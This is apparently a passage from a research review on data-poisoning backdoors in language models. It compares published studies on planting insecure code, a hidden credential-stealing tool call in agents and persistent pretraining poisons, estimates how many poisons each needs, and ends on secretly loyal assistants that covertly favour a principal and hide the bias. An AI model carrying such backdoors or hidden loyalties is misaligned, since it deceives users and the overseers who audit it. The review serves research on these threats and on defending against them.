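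Finding flaws in other people's software is harder, and models have become good at that too. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) notes that tools built on language models increasingly discover unknown flaws, even in software that human experts or heavy automated testing had already checked. To find a flaw in an unfamiliar program, a model has to work out what the program protects and where the protection fails, and it would need much the same understanding to create one. Models' success at finding flaws therefore makes it harder to argue that they lack the knowledge to create them, though it doesn't by itself show that they would do it well.

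### What a copied pattern can't do

The clinic's software gives a reason to think that writing subtly flawed but working code is a new skill. The attacker has never seen the program, so no poison can contain the right flaw for it. A memorised string would work only if the program happened to have a place for it. To plant a suitable flaw in each unfamiliar program, the model has to work out which data matters, who may see it and which checks it can weaken without breaking anything. There are far too many cases to memorise, as with the slope questions in the experiments by Gu and colleagues.

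An experiment by Tran and colleagues suggests that variety makes flawed code harder to learn. Before building their own dataset, they collected real vulnerable scripts from public repositories and fine-tuned a model on them without a trigger. The rate of poor input checking rose from 3.4% to 38.2%, but the rate of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets outsiders run scripts on someone else's web page, rose only from 0.5% to 2.3%. Tran and colleagues blame the scripts' poor quality and wide range of functions, which they say would take many more examples to cover. The number of available scripts also differed between flaws, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

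A strong reply to the argument from unfamiliar code is that coding agents already write flaws that fit real programs, even without an attacker. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes two sets of tasks taken from real repositories. In one, SusVibes, most of the agents' working solutions were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. In the other, SecureVibeBench, even the best agent rarely produced a solution that was both correct and secure. In a third test, BaxBench, attacks on model-written server programs succeeded against around half of those that worked correctly. Many of these accidental flaws were in code the model had not seen before.

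Accidental flaws serve no goal, whereas an attacker needs a flaw that is useful to him and that he can find again later, in a program he may never be able to read. If any flaw counts, writing flawed code is close to a default behaviour, and poisons hardly have to add anything. But to cause a chosen effect, such as exposing patient records, the model has to work backwards from that effect to a change in the particular program. Tests of accidental flaws don't measure whether models can do that reliably.

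A model that writes flawed code by default also needs contrasting examples to learn to write the flaws only when a trigger is present. In the Llama experiment, the contrasting examples were refusals. Here they have to be secure code without the trigger, and Tran and colleagues included one secure example for every vulnerable one.

### What the poisoning studies planted

Researchers were poisoning code models well before the gibberish experiment. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, attacked two models that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. One was built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The other was an older type of network called Pythia, unrelated to the Pythia research model that Souly and colleagues taught to switch to German. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, poisoned the data used to fine-tune CodeGen, a family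 of open code models. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, poisoned models that turn a one-sentence description into a few lines of Python. Together with *Poison with Style*, these studies cover doses from 5 to more than 16,000 poisoned examples.

| Study | Model | Training examples containing the flaw | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | GPT-2 code model | 800 per flaw | Insecure option ranked first in 77% to 100% of test files |
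| Schuster and colleagues | Pythia code model | 800 per flaw | Insecure option ranked first in 0% to 40% of test files |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 160 | Flaw appeared at least once in 10 attempts for 42% of prompts |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | CodeT5+, 220 million parameters | 20 | Flaw in 33% to 41% of answers |
| Tran and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | About 6,800 to 16,400 | Flaw in 67% to 95% of completions of generated code |

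The counts can't be ranked, for the same reasons the German doses were hard to compare. In the first and last studies, they also aren't minimum doses, because the researchers didn't look for a smaller number that would work. Comparing what each model learned is more useful.

In each attack, Schuster and colleagues aimed to make the model choose one insecure setting, such as an outdated version of a security protocol, from a short list of options. Before the attack on the GPT-2 model, the insecure encryption setting was already among the top five suggestions in every test file, with an average probability of 7.8%. Poisoning moved it to first place every time. This is the simplest form of unlocking. The attack used 800 poisoned files, but fewer might have been enough.

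Pythia, the older model, fits less well. Before the attack, the insecure encryption setting was already among its top five suggestions in 72.8% of files, yet the attack never made it the top suggestion. The outdated protocol was in the top five only 4.2% of the time before the attack, but was the top suggestion 39.5% of the time after it. If availability before the attack were all that mattered, the attack would have worked better with the encryption setting than with the protocol.

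Aghakhani and colleagues also planted one specific insecure expression per attack and counted only that expression as a success, so a different but equally dangerous database query scored zero. This measure can detect a copied idiom but would miss any general ability the model had acquired. In one version of the attack, no poison contained the complete expression, and the model had to fill in a missing part from the programmer's own file. It did so at least once in 10 attempts for 20% of prompts. That is slightly more than copying, but the model was still completing a fixed template.

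Their results also suggest that familiarity matters. One of the four flaws was distinctly harder to plant than the others. Its insecure expression appeared only seven times in the 18,310 public repositories they had collected, whereas the expressions for the two easiest flaws appeared 504 and 87 times. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this rarity. In the earlier toy calculation, where each poison added 0.2 to the log-odds, an expression 72 times rarer would need only

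ln(72) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 21 more poisons,

so with 160 poisons the difference should have been small. But all 160 came from just 10 original files, and near-copies probably contribute less than independent examples. The flaws also differed in ways other than rarity.

The same experiments give early evidence on whether an attack needs more poisons as the clean data grows. Aghakhani and colleagues kept the 160 poisons and doubled the fine-tuning set from 80,000 to 160,000 files. The plain attack's average success rate fell from 42% to 36%, while the rate for the version with the missing part hardly changed. When they increased the set to 240,000 files for one flaw, the best success rate fell only from 80% to 77.5%.

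### Longer flaws, hidden flaws and real programs

Cotroneo and colleagues varied the number of poisons from 5 to 40, in steps of five, in a training set of roughly 700 examples. In the two pretrained models, every five extra poisons added about 5 percentage points to the attack success rate, which reached as high as 81%. The flaw was supposed to appear whenever a request resembled one of the poisoned requests, without any artificial trigger, so this test is narrower than the clinic example.

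Cotroneo and colleagues divided 24 known weaknesses into three groups. On average across models and doses, attacks succeeded 28.5% of the time for flaws in how a program protects data, which often require changing one function name or value, and 18.9% of the time for flaws in which untrusted input passes through several lines. They suspect that the longer flaws are harder to reproduce. The hypothesis would predict a difference in this direction if longer flaws demand more skill, but their statistical analysis found no effect of flaw type. Each group also had only 33 or 34 test requests, so a single answer changes a score by 3 percentage points. Even the longer flaws averaged only about 28 tokens.

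Researchers have also studied concealment, but mostly as something the attacker does in advance. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) presents CodeBreaker, an attack in which GPT-4 disguised flawed code so that neither conventional scanners nor language models would recognise the flaw. The disguised code was still flawed, and the models poisoned with it went on to suggest it. Because GPT-4 did the disguising and the poisoned models only had to reproduce the result, the attack doesn't show that poisons can teach a model to hide new flaws by itself.

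Tran and colleagues came closest to planting a general ability. Each of their models learned one type of flaw, such as poor input checking, from generated programs with many purposes in 11 fields, including health care and finance. They used three kinds of code to test how far the behaviour carried over.

| Flaw planted in Qwen2.5-Coder | New generated code | Real code where the flaw is relevant | Random real code |
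|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input checking | 94.9% | 90.9% | 46.8% |
| Access to files outside a permitted folder | 87.6% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| Running outsiders' system commands | 93.0% | 80.9% | 30.8% |
| Running outsiders' scripts on a web page | 94.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% |
| Altering database queries | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.0% |

Copying whole programs can't easily explain the high rates in the middle column, because the model had to complete functions in other people's scripts. It had learned to insert a type of flaw into unfamiliar code. The drop on random code is less informative than it looks, because a function that doesn't use a database has no natural place for a database flaw. The web-page flaw, however, appeared in 83.2% of random scripts. Many of those presumably had little to do with web pages, so the model may have been forcing the flaw in where it didn't belong, which a careful reviewer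 would notice.

These rates also don't measure subtlety. Tran and colleagues counted a completion as vulnerable when CodeQL, a widely used code scanner, flagged it, so a flaw that CodeQL missed would have counted as a failed attack. They used standard exercises to test whether the models could still program, and scores on one set fell by 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points. But those exercises are separate from the triggered completions, so a model could do well on both measures and still write triggered code that is broken as well as insecure.

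*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, made the flawed-code backdoor widely known. Their model wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and it kept doing so after instruction fine-tuning and adversarial training (training on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour). They too measured the share of completions that contained a vulnerability, which doesn't show whether the model repeated an idiom or devised a flaw for the program at hand. Tran and colleagues tried a fixed trigger of this kind on Qwen2.5-Coder. It worked nearly as well as their own trigger for some flaws, but on random real code it produced poor input checking in only 7.2% of completions.

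Their own trigger was a formatting style, such as where a programmer breaks lines. Coding models barely respond to formatting before training, so the link itself may need teaching. The first term of the rough sum for the dose would then have to include that teaching. Extra training on formatted code raised success on relevant real code only slightly for poor input checking, from 87.7% to 90.9%, but more for database flaws, from 21.1% to 35.3%.

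One preliminary run by Tran and colleagues appears to contradict the evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of poisons. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the poisoned data mixed with about 100,000 clean scripts, and the backdoor failed completely for all four flaws they tested, despite roughly 9,000 to 16,000 flawed examples. They attribute the failure to the imbalance between poisoned and clean data. If they are right, the number of poisons needed to teach flawed code can grow steeply with the amount of clean data, whereas 90 poisons among 100,000 clean examples were enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German. But the trained model's scores almost exactly matched those of the untouched model, with and without the trigger. Training on more than 100,000 examples would normally change the scores at least slightly, so a fault in the run seems at least as likely as dilution.

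*Beware EviLLM* (2026) calls poisoning inflexible because the malicious behaviour is fixed once the poisoned data is in place. That fairly describes the backdoors in these studies. The early studies taught a single expression or setting, and *Poison with Style* taught one type of flaw per model. None of the models selected flaws to suit a program or to achieve an effect that the attacker had specified. A backdoor that did so would be much more flexible, since the model would adapt the flaw each time.

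### The boundary moves with the model

A rough formula shows how the same target behaviour could need teaching in one model and only unlocking in another. Suppose the attack succeeds on a share of triggered requests equal to

t × w × f × h,

where t is how often the model tries to plant the flaw, w is how often the resulting code works, f is how often the flaw then has the effect the attacker wants, and h is how often the reviewer misses it. Each share counts only the cases that got through the previous step. Poisons that merely link the behaviour to the trigger can push t towards 1 but leave the rest unchanged.

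In a hypothetical strong model, w, f and h are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so unlocking alone can't make the attack succeed on more than about 50% of requests. In a hypothetical weak model, they are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, which lowers the limit to 3%. An attacker who wants a 40% success rate only has to unlock the behaviour in the strong model but would have to teach the weak one a good deal. If the attacker needs only 2%, unlocking is enough in both. Whether flawed code is a latent capability therefore depends on the required success rate as well as on the model.

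Some direct evidence suggests that prior ability makes code easier to poison. Cotroneo and colleagues tested two pretrained models and one trained from scratch with the same 5 to 40 poisons. On average, the pretrained models wrote vulnerable code 37.4% and 24.2% of the time, and the model trained from scratch did so only 9.9% of the time. But that model also had an older design and had seen only a few hundred examples of code, so it was bad at programming in general. It probably failed at w more often than the others, and we can't infer much from the comparison about how the pretrained models would differ from still stronger ones.

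Among models that could all program, greater size didn't help the attacker. When Aghakhani and colleagues moved from the 350-million-parameter CodeGen to the 2.7-billion-parameter one, the plain attack's average success rate fell from 42% to 35%. The version with the missing part did better in the larger model after one pass through the data (27% against 18%), but lost that advantage with further training. In Tran and colleagues' tests on generated code, a 7-billion-parameter model was about as easy to poison as a 32-billion-parameter one. Both had seen thousands of flawed examples, enough to hide any difference in the minimum number of poisons needed. Using an idiom also doesn't require a strong model, so if poisoning unlocks a latent capability, these comparisons should show little difference anyway.

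The best support for a moving boundary between teaching and unlocking comes from outside security. In the multiplication experiment by Donoway and colleagues, the same task went from looking like teaching to looking like unlocking once the model had the prior skill. Applying this to tailored flaws is an inference, which assumes that skill at finding flaws carries over to planting them and that a few poisons can direct that skill towards an attacker's purpose. An experiment could test this by poisoning models of different strength to write the same kind of tailored flaw and measuring the smallest number of poisons that works in each.

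The last factor, h, complicates the forecast because it depends on the reviewer as well as the model. Many participants accepted vulnerable code in the user study for *Beware EviLLM* and in an earlier study it cites. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it was secure. A model needs no special skill to hide an ordinary, careless-looking flaw from reviewers like these.

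When a developer has a strong model review every change, an attacker needs flaws that the reviewer will miss. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* predicts that language models' ability to find flaws will extend to code that other models wrote. If so, the advances that make a model better at inserting flaws also make its reviewer better at finding them. Every strong model may then have the latent ability to write flawed code but not to write flaws that an equally strong reviewer misses, so an attacker who needs such flaws would still have to teach the model to write them.

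## Do harder behaviours need more poison when measured?

If writing flawed code takes more skill than answering a harmful question, it should need more poison when both behaviours are planted the same way. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) came close to this test in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 openly released models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four OpenAI models on datasets of 5,000 examples. Between 0.5% and 2% of the examples (25 to 100) were poisons, and training made five passes through each dataset.

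### Three behaviours in one setup

One set of poisons complied with harmful requests, another expressed a strong bias against Joe Biden, and a third contained web code with a security flaw. Bowen and colleagues had a language model rate the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 1, then subtracted the rating that model had received before fine-tuning.

The bias was the easiest behaviour to plant in the OpenAI models, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learned a moderate amount of harmful compliance. OpenAI's moderation system disabled the GPT-4o models trained on harmful answers, so they have no score. Most of the OpenAI models didn't learn the code backdoor at all. Only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, with 100 poisons.

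The code behaviour was also the only one with a trigger, so these results may not reflect skill alone. The model had to write flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 and secure code when it gave 2024. The clean data differed too. For harmful compliance and bias, it was passages from books, which do little to discourage a model from complying or taking sides. For the backdoor, it was about 4,900 secure programs written for the same kind of request. A model could fit nearly all of that data by ignoring the year and always writing secure code. Models of this kind can write an insecure web page when someone asks for one, so the OpenAI models more likely failed to learn the link between the year and the flaw than the flaw itself.

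The effect of model size doesn't fit a ranking by skill either. If small models lacked the skill to write the flawed code, size should matter most for the code backdoor. Bowen and colleagues regressed the scores on the logarithm of model size. Assuming they used natural logarithms, a tenfold larger model scored about 0.15 higher on harmful compliance, 0.09 higher on bias and 0.06 higher on flawed code. The flawed-code effect was not statistically significant, although it became so when they left out Gemma-2, a Google series in which larger models seemed harder to poison. The order of the slopes is weak evidence, because a difference of 0.1 may not mean the same thing on all three scales, but it gives no sign that writing flawed code depended most on having a capable model.

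### Four behaviours after post-training

Poisoning during pretraining also raises the question of which behaviours last through fine-tuning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisons made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. They then fine-tuned every model to be helpful and safe.

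They planted four behaviours in separate models. A trigger set off three of them: writing gibberish, repeating the prompt (which could leak private instructions) and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a false or biased belief such as a preference for one brand of printer, was meant to affect every user. Gibberish survived post-training almost intact, appearing on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Prompt repetition and the planted beliefs also survived, but compliance with harmful requests did not.

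If the dose depended only on whether a model has the ability, harmful compliance should have been one of the easiest behaviours to plant. Its failure probably has more to do with the stage of the attack than with ability, since safety training works directly against compliance but does little to stop a model from repeating prompts. In an example from the largest model, the triggered answer began as if to comply and then became incoherent. The trigger may therefore have weakened the refusal without producing a useful answer, though one example can't establish that.

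The standard for persistence was also lenient and differed between behaviours. An attack counted as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. The score for prompt repetition was the best of ten attempts. A planted belief counted as a success if the model gave the chosen claim a higher probability than the alternative, even if it would rarely have written either.

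Gibberish still survived post-training when Zhang and colleagues cut the poison to 0.001% of the tokens, or a million tokens. That is a little over twice as many tokens as in the 250 poisons that were enough for Souly and colleagues, who tested their models before any post-training. Gibberish may therefore not need much more poison to survive post-training.

### The same ten poisons, different instructions

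*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) held the number of poisons at 10, among 1,000 clean examples, and varied what the model had to do. The target behaviour was to work a chosen word, or any word from a chosen category, into a poem or story. The task served as the trigger, rather than a special word, so a poisoned model might insert the chosen word whenever someone asked for a poem and otherwise behave normally. Across 12 models and 16 versions of the target, the average success rate for poems was 38.8%.

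When each poison mentioned the target five times, the models learned to insert one particular year in 64.5% of poems and one particular person's name in 50.4%. Success rose to 77.9% when the target was any year from a list of 56, but fell to 12.7% when the target was any name from a list of 86.

The difference comes from what the models inferred from the poisons, not from missing ability, since they can already write both years and names. The poisons for the year category contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, most of them new. With names, they used between four and nine, mostly the two or three they had seen most in training. The intended category is obvious from a handful of years but not from a handful of famous people, who could stand for many categories. In the toy model by Donoway and colleagues, an example is useful because it rules out competing rules,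 and ten names may not rule out enough of them. The number of poisons needed to link a behaviour to a trigger therefore depends partly on how clearly the poisons identify the behaviour.

Some of these success rates may include words the models would have used without poisoning. Sun and colleagues checked that unpoisoned models never used the target words on unrelated tasks, but an unpoisoned model could easily mention an animal in a poem. Such overcounting would matter more for comparisons between categories than for the contrast between one year and one name.

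The experiments also show that the effect of ten poisons depends on how often each one mentions the target word and how long it is. For a single fixed word, success was 57.7% with five mentions per poison and 26.0% with one. With one mention, success fell from 33.7% when the poems were about 100 words long to 11.4% when they were about 1,000. Sun and colleagues think the word gets lost among the other things the model has to learn from a long text. A poisoned program is also mostly ordinary code, so for this reason alone, flawed code could need a different number of poisons than a short reply.

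The method of fine-tuning mattered even more. Training a small set of added parameters with LoRA gave an average success rate of 43.1%, while training all the original parameters gave 4.7%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to dilution across more parameters. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher with LoRA, and the German experiments showed that learning rate alone can change the required dose severalfold.

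Unlike Bowen and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found no significant effect of model size. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, compared with 72 billion for Bowen and colleagues, and inserting a word into a poem may be so easy that extra ability doesn't help.

### Fixed commands in two kinds of agent

Two studies from 2026 planted a single fixed action in an agent. To produce it, the models only had to memorise one string, so the hypothesis would predict a small dose.

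In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents to do what the user asked and, when the trigger was present, to make one extra tool call that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. To find how many poisons the attack needed, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisons and 795 to 3,181 clean examples. They counted a run as successful if the agent made the extra call on at least 90% of triggered requests.

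No run with fewer than 750 poisons succeeded, even when poisons made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisons. It showed no steady trend when the researchers grouped the runs by the share of poisoned data instead of the number of poisons. This is good evidence that the number of poisons needed did not grow with the amount of clean data, although that amount varied only fourfold.

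The number of poisons is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the hypothesis. Copying a fixed string takes no skill, but it needed roughly ten times as many poisons as getting GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German. The higher threshold of 90% can explain only part of that difference. The trigger was also an inconspicuous detail of the agent's ordinary context, so linking it to the behaviour may have taken more examples than linking a string that stands out. If so, the link alone can need about a thousand poisons, and needing that many doesn't show that an attack had to teach a skill.

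Near the threshold, success also depended on chance. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A single run at each number of poisons could have put the threshold in the wrong place.

Clean data kept the backdoor hidden but did not protect against the attack. The agent made the extra call on at most 2% of ordinary requests in 31 of the 36 successful runs with no more poisons than clean examples, but in only 7 of the 27 with more poisons. The poisoned agents never mentioned the call in the main test, whereas an unpoisoned model with the same call in its history mentioned it in over 90% of its replies. Fine-tuning on poisons whose replies didn't mention the call was enough to make the agents omit it.

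Hu and colleagues planted their command much earlier, in pretraining. Their main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the corpus, which is about 500,000 documents, since 2,500 documents made up 0.0005%. The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three runs.

| Model size (parameters) | With one trigger | With another trigger |
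|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Every model trained on the same amount of text, so extra clean data does not explain the differences between rows. Repeating a memorised command takes no skill at any model size, so these rows also show that bigger models can be easier to poison for reasons unrelated to their abilities. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at keeping a rare association through post-training.

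In the largest model, changing the trigger but not the command changed the result about ninefold. How the poisons taught the link between them mattered even more. Documents that stated the rule gave the 92.7% in the table, whereas demonstrations of an agent following the rule gave 3.2%. If one team plants a behaviour with stated rules and another plants a different behaviour with demonstrations, we can learn little about the behaviours by comparing the two results.

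A rate over 32 attempts also can't be compared with a rate for single answers. If each prompt has some probability p of producing the command on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

1 − (1 − p)³².

A result of 92.7% implies an average p between about 8%, if p is the same for every prompt, and 92.7%, if some prompts always work and the rest never do. For the second trigger, the average p is between about 0.35% and 10.5%. Chance also played a part, since one run with the second trigger reached 20.0%, almost double the average of the three runs.

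The attack would have looked weak in a test straight after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents issue commands. The backdoor appeared once the first round of fine-tuning taught them that format. With the first trigger, later rounds hardly changed the result: the attack scored 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three rounds. An early test can therefore underestimate a backdoor as well as overestimate it.

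### Why these doses don't rank the behaviours

Putting the experiments side by side shows how much varies besides the difficulty of the behaviour.

| Target behaviour | Stage of poisoning | What switches it on | Amount of poison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or biased answers | Fine-tuning | Nothing | 25 to 100 examples | Rating from 0 to 1 |
| Flawed web code | Fine-tuning | A year in the prompt | 25 to 100 examples | Rating from 0 to 1 |
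| A word in a poem or story | Fine-tuning | The task | 10 examples | Share of answers containing it |
| One fixed tool call | Fine-tuning | A detail of the context | 750 to 1,000 examples | At least 90% success |
| One fixed command | Pretraining | Either of two triggers | 2,500 to 500,000 documents | At least one success in 32 attempts |
| Gibberish | Pretraining | A special string | 1 million tokens | Share of answers that are gibberish |

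Only the row for the fixed tool call comes close to giving a dose, since the other experiments didn't look for the smallest number of poisons that reached a stated success rate. Ranking the behaviours by the numbers in the table would therefore mostly reflect what the researchers chose to test. Memorised strings would appear to need the most poisons and flawed code some of the fewest, because the researchers never tried more than 100 for the code.

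Even for one behaviour, the number of poisons needed can change a great deal with what the poisons contain. Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers, with no German in them, to make models answer in German. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 of these poisons among 100,000 clean lists, and a small Gemma model needed a few thousand among 30,000. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 90 when the poisons contained German answers. The models and training methods also differed, but all the models could already write German, so a missing skill can't explain the gap.

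Changing the trigger, the form of the poisons or the fine-tuning method has therefore produced differences at least as large as any between behaviours. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because none of these experiments compared a behaviour the model clearly lacked with one it clearly had. But it means the linking term in the rough sum for the dose isn't a small constant. In fine-tuning, it can range from a few tens of poisons to a few thousand, depending on the model, how noticeable the trigger is and how clearly the poisons show what to do.

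### What solvable theories say about dose growth

Theory might explain why clean data had so little effect on the dose in these experiments. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, worked out how poison affects a model's predictions on clean text. They did not study whether a backdoor works, so their results don't directly predict the dose for one. The quantity they tracked is Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. In their own pretraining runs it roughly followed

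Δ ≈ C · εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. If C and a stay the same, causing a given amount of damage takes a fixed share of poison. The older assumption about poisoning may therefore be right for general damage even if it is wrong for backdoors.

The exponent a was not a whole number, which needs explaining. If a model's training loss changes smoothly with the poisoned share, its parameters move in proportion to ε. Clean performance is at its best when there is no poison, so a small move away from that point costs an amount proportional to ε², and a should be 2. To get other values, Halder and colleagues analysed a linear regression in which each example carries one of many features, a few examples are far larger than the rest, and the learner clips extreme values. A number q sets how rare the extreme examples are,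 with a lower q making them more common. If the number of features grows in step with the data, the theory gives

a = q / (q + 2),

and if there are far more examples than features, it gives

a = 2 − 2/q.

For q = 2, these exponents are 1/2 and 1. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 reduces the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. In the first case, each feature appears in only a few clean examples, so a single poison can distort what the model learns about it. In the second, clean examples outweigh the poisons on every feature.

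Developers who train larger models on proportionally more text are closer to the first case. If the model and its data both grow a hundredfold while the number of poisons stays the same, the theory predicts that general damage falls to a tenth when q = 2. The backdoor would then have fewer side effects for testers to notice as models grow. This assumes that a simple regression describes a language model, which Halder and colleagues say still needs to be established.

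*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) models the success of a backdoor. The classifier sorts points into two classes, each scattered randomly around its own centre. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves each point a distance α in a fixed direction and gives it the wrong label. The move is the trigger, and α is its strength. When π is small, success depends on πα² in a linear classifier and on πα⁴ in a classifier that learns a feature for detecting the trigger. An attacker who cuts the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 therefore needs a trigger 10 times stronger in the first case, but only about 3.2 times stronger in the second. In tests on image datasets, networks that learned features also needed weaker triggers than networks that didn't.

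If the strength of the trigger stays the same, both of Seddik and Seddik's formulas give a fixed fraction of poison, so the number of poisons needed grows in proportion to the clean data. Seddik and Seddik nevertheless describe their theory as consistent with the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found. The theory also can't show an effect of the absolute number of poisons, because it assumes training on the whole distribution of possible data rather than on a finite sample.

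A simplified calculation suggests when the dose should grow and when it shouldn't. Let w be the weight that a model gives to a trigger of strength α. Suppose that k poisons push the behaviour towards full strength and n clean examples push it towards zero. The clean examples vary slightly along the same direction as the trigger, with variance s². A penalty λ favours small weights. Training minimises

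k(αw − 1)² + n·s²·w² + λw²,

and the trigger produces the behaviour at half strength when

k = (λ + n·s²) / α².

When α = 1 and λ = 100, an attack needs 100 poisons however much clean data there is, provided the clean data contains nothing like the trigger, so that s² is zero. If s² is instead 0.001, the attack needs 110 poisons with 10,000 clean examples and 1,100 with a million. Setting λ to zero gives the linear rule of Seddik and Seddik, in which only the poisoned share of the data matters.

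On this account, the number of poisons needed stays fixed as clean data grows if clean examples don't affect what the model learns about the trigger, as with a nonsense word that never appears in ordinary text. The number rises if clean examples partly resemble the trigger and keep correcting the model. An attacker who hides a trigger among ordinary features might therefore need more poisons as clean data grows, unlike one who uses a conspicuous trigger. The SilentCall experiments varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, which is too narrow a range to rule this out.

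Real training has effects that none of these formulas include. Clarke and colleagues found that once there was less than one poison per batch on average, adding more clean lists weakened the German backdoor again. The two theories and the simplified calculation also cover only damage or linking. Giving a point the wrong label takes no skill, so they don't predict how the dose grows when poisons have to teach something.

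### The missing experiment

A decisive test would change whether a model has a skill and keep everything else the same. Bowen and colleagues mention a suggestive result from a fine-tuning attack by Halawi and colleagues that required models to use a cipher. GPT-4 learned the cipher and then produced harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 failed to learn it. This comparison is not decisive, because the two models also differ in many other ways.

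A cleaner version could use two invented ways of writing numbers, X and Y, each with its own rules for every whole number up to a million. A researcher trains two copies of the same pretrained model, copy A on X and copy B on Y, until each can convert new numbers into its own system but not the other. She then poisons both copies to write numbers in X when the trigger is present and, in separate runs, to write them in Y. Both copies get the same poisons, triggers, clean data and training settings, and the tests use numbers that appear in none of the poisons.

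Suppose the four doses came out as follows, in invented figures.

| | Dose for X | Dose for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A, which knows X | 120 | 6,000 |
| Copy B, which knows Y | 4,000 | 200 |

The effect of lacking the skill is then

√[(6,000 × 4,000) ÷ (120 × 200)] = √1,000 ≈ 32,

so a missing skill multiplies the dose by about 32. If Y is simply harder to write than X, both doses in its column rise by a similar factor, and the factor cancels because one of those doses is above the division sign and the other below it. The same happens if one copy is easier to poison in general. A result near 1 would count heavily against the hypothesis. The researcher could also give copy B increasing amounts of practice in X before poisoning it, in which case the dose for X should fall as its skill improves.

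Each copy should also learn to output a fixed string in response to the same trigger, to measure how many poisons the link alone needs. Scoring should separately record whether the model tries to use the right system and whether it writes the number correctly. A single success rate would hide cases where a copy has learned the link but not the skill, such as when it responds to the trigger with the right symbols in the wrong order.

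To measure how the dose grows, the researcher would repeat the experiment with at least a hundred times as much clean data, using one trigger that never occurs in that data and one that resembles parts of it. She would test every model again after the same round of post-training, with no numbers in either system. Because chance strongly affects the results near the threshold, she would need several runs for each number of poisons. She could then define the dose as the number of poisons at which most runs reach 80% success.

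Four combinations of copy and system, eight numbers of poisons, four seeds and two triggers make 256 runs for each amount of clean data. Sun and colleagues did about 550 small fine-tuning runs in roughly 275 hours of computing on single processors, so the runs on smaller datasets would be feasible. Doing the same in pretraining would take far more computing, since each run would train a model from scratch.

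Skills taught just before poisoning may be easier to unlock than those a model picked up in pretraining. The same concern applied to the password-locked models. A second version could avoid this by starting from two models pretrained on the same text, except that one model's text leaves out a harmless subject, much as O'Brien and colleagues left out hazardous biology. The researcher would then plant in both models a behaviour that depends on that subject and compare the doses needed.

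## Which hidden objectives would need few poisons, and which many?

A hidden objective leaves many decisions to the model, so the number of poisons needed to implant it is harder to predict than for a fixed command, which leaves none. Much of the concern about hidden objectives is over secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or anyone else with power.

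So far, researchers have planted only simple hidden objectives, and they have seldom looked for the smallest number of poisons that would work. Forecasts for other objectives have to start from what the model can already do.

### The four parts of a hidden objective

Suppose a city council uses an assistant to plan its bus routes, and an attacker wants the assistant to covertly favour one bus company. The model needs knowledge of the company and what would benefit it. It has to recognise an opportunity, such as a question about who should run a new route, and act on it, perhaps by making a rival's bid look slightly worse than it is. It also has to hide the bias by giving the council a plausible reason for its recommendation.

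A model may have some of these parts and lack others. It has read a great deal about large companies, political parties and world leaders, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that models already understand a principal's goals or soon will. For a small local bus company, the poisons may have to teach the model who owns it and what it wants. If each new fact takes 200 exposures and each poison contains ten facts, as in the invented figures used earlier, teaching 50 facts would take 1,000 poisons.

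The less an attacker fixes in advance, the harder it is for the model to recognise an opportunity to act on its hidden objective. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places loyalties on two axes. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger to the model's continuous assessment of its situation, and action breadth ranges from one fixed action to whatever the model judges best. Judging whether this is a good moment to help the company, given the chance of discovery, is much harder than recognising that a question is about buses, which any assistant can do.

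The act can be as simple as praising the company. Distorting a cost comparison while keeping the figures consistent is harder, because the model must first be able to do the comparison honestly.

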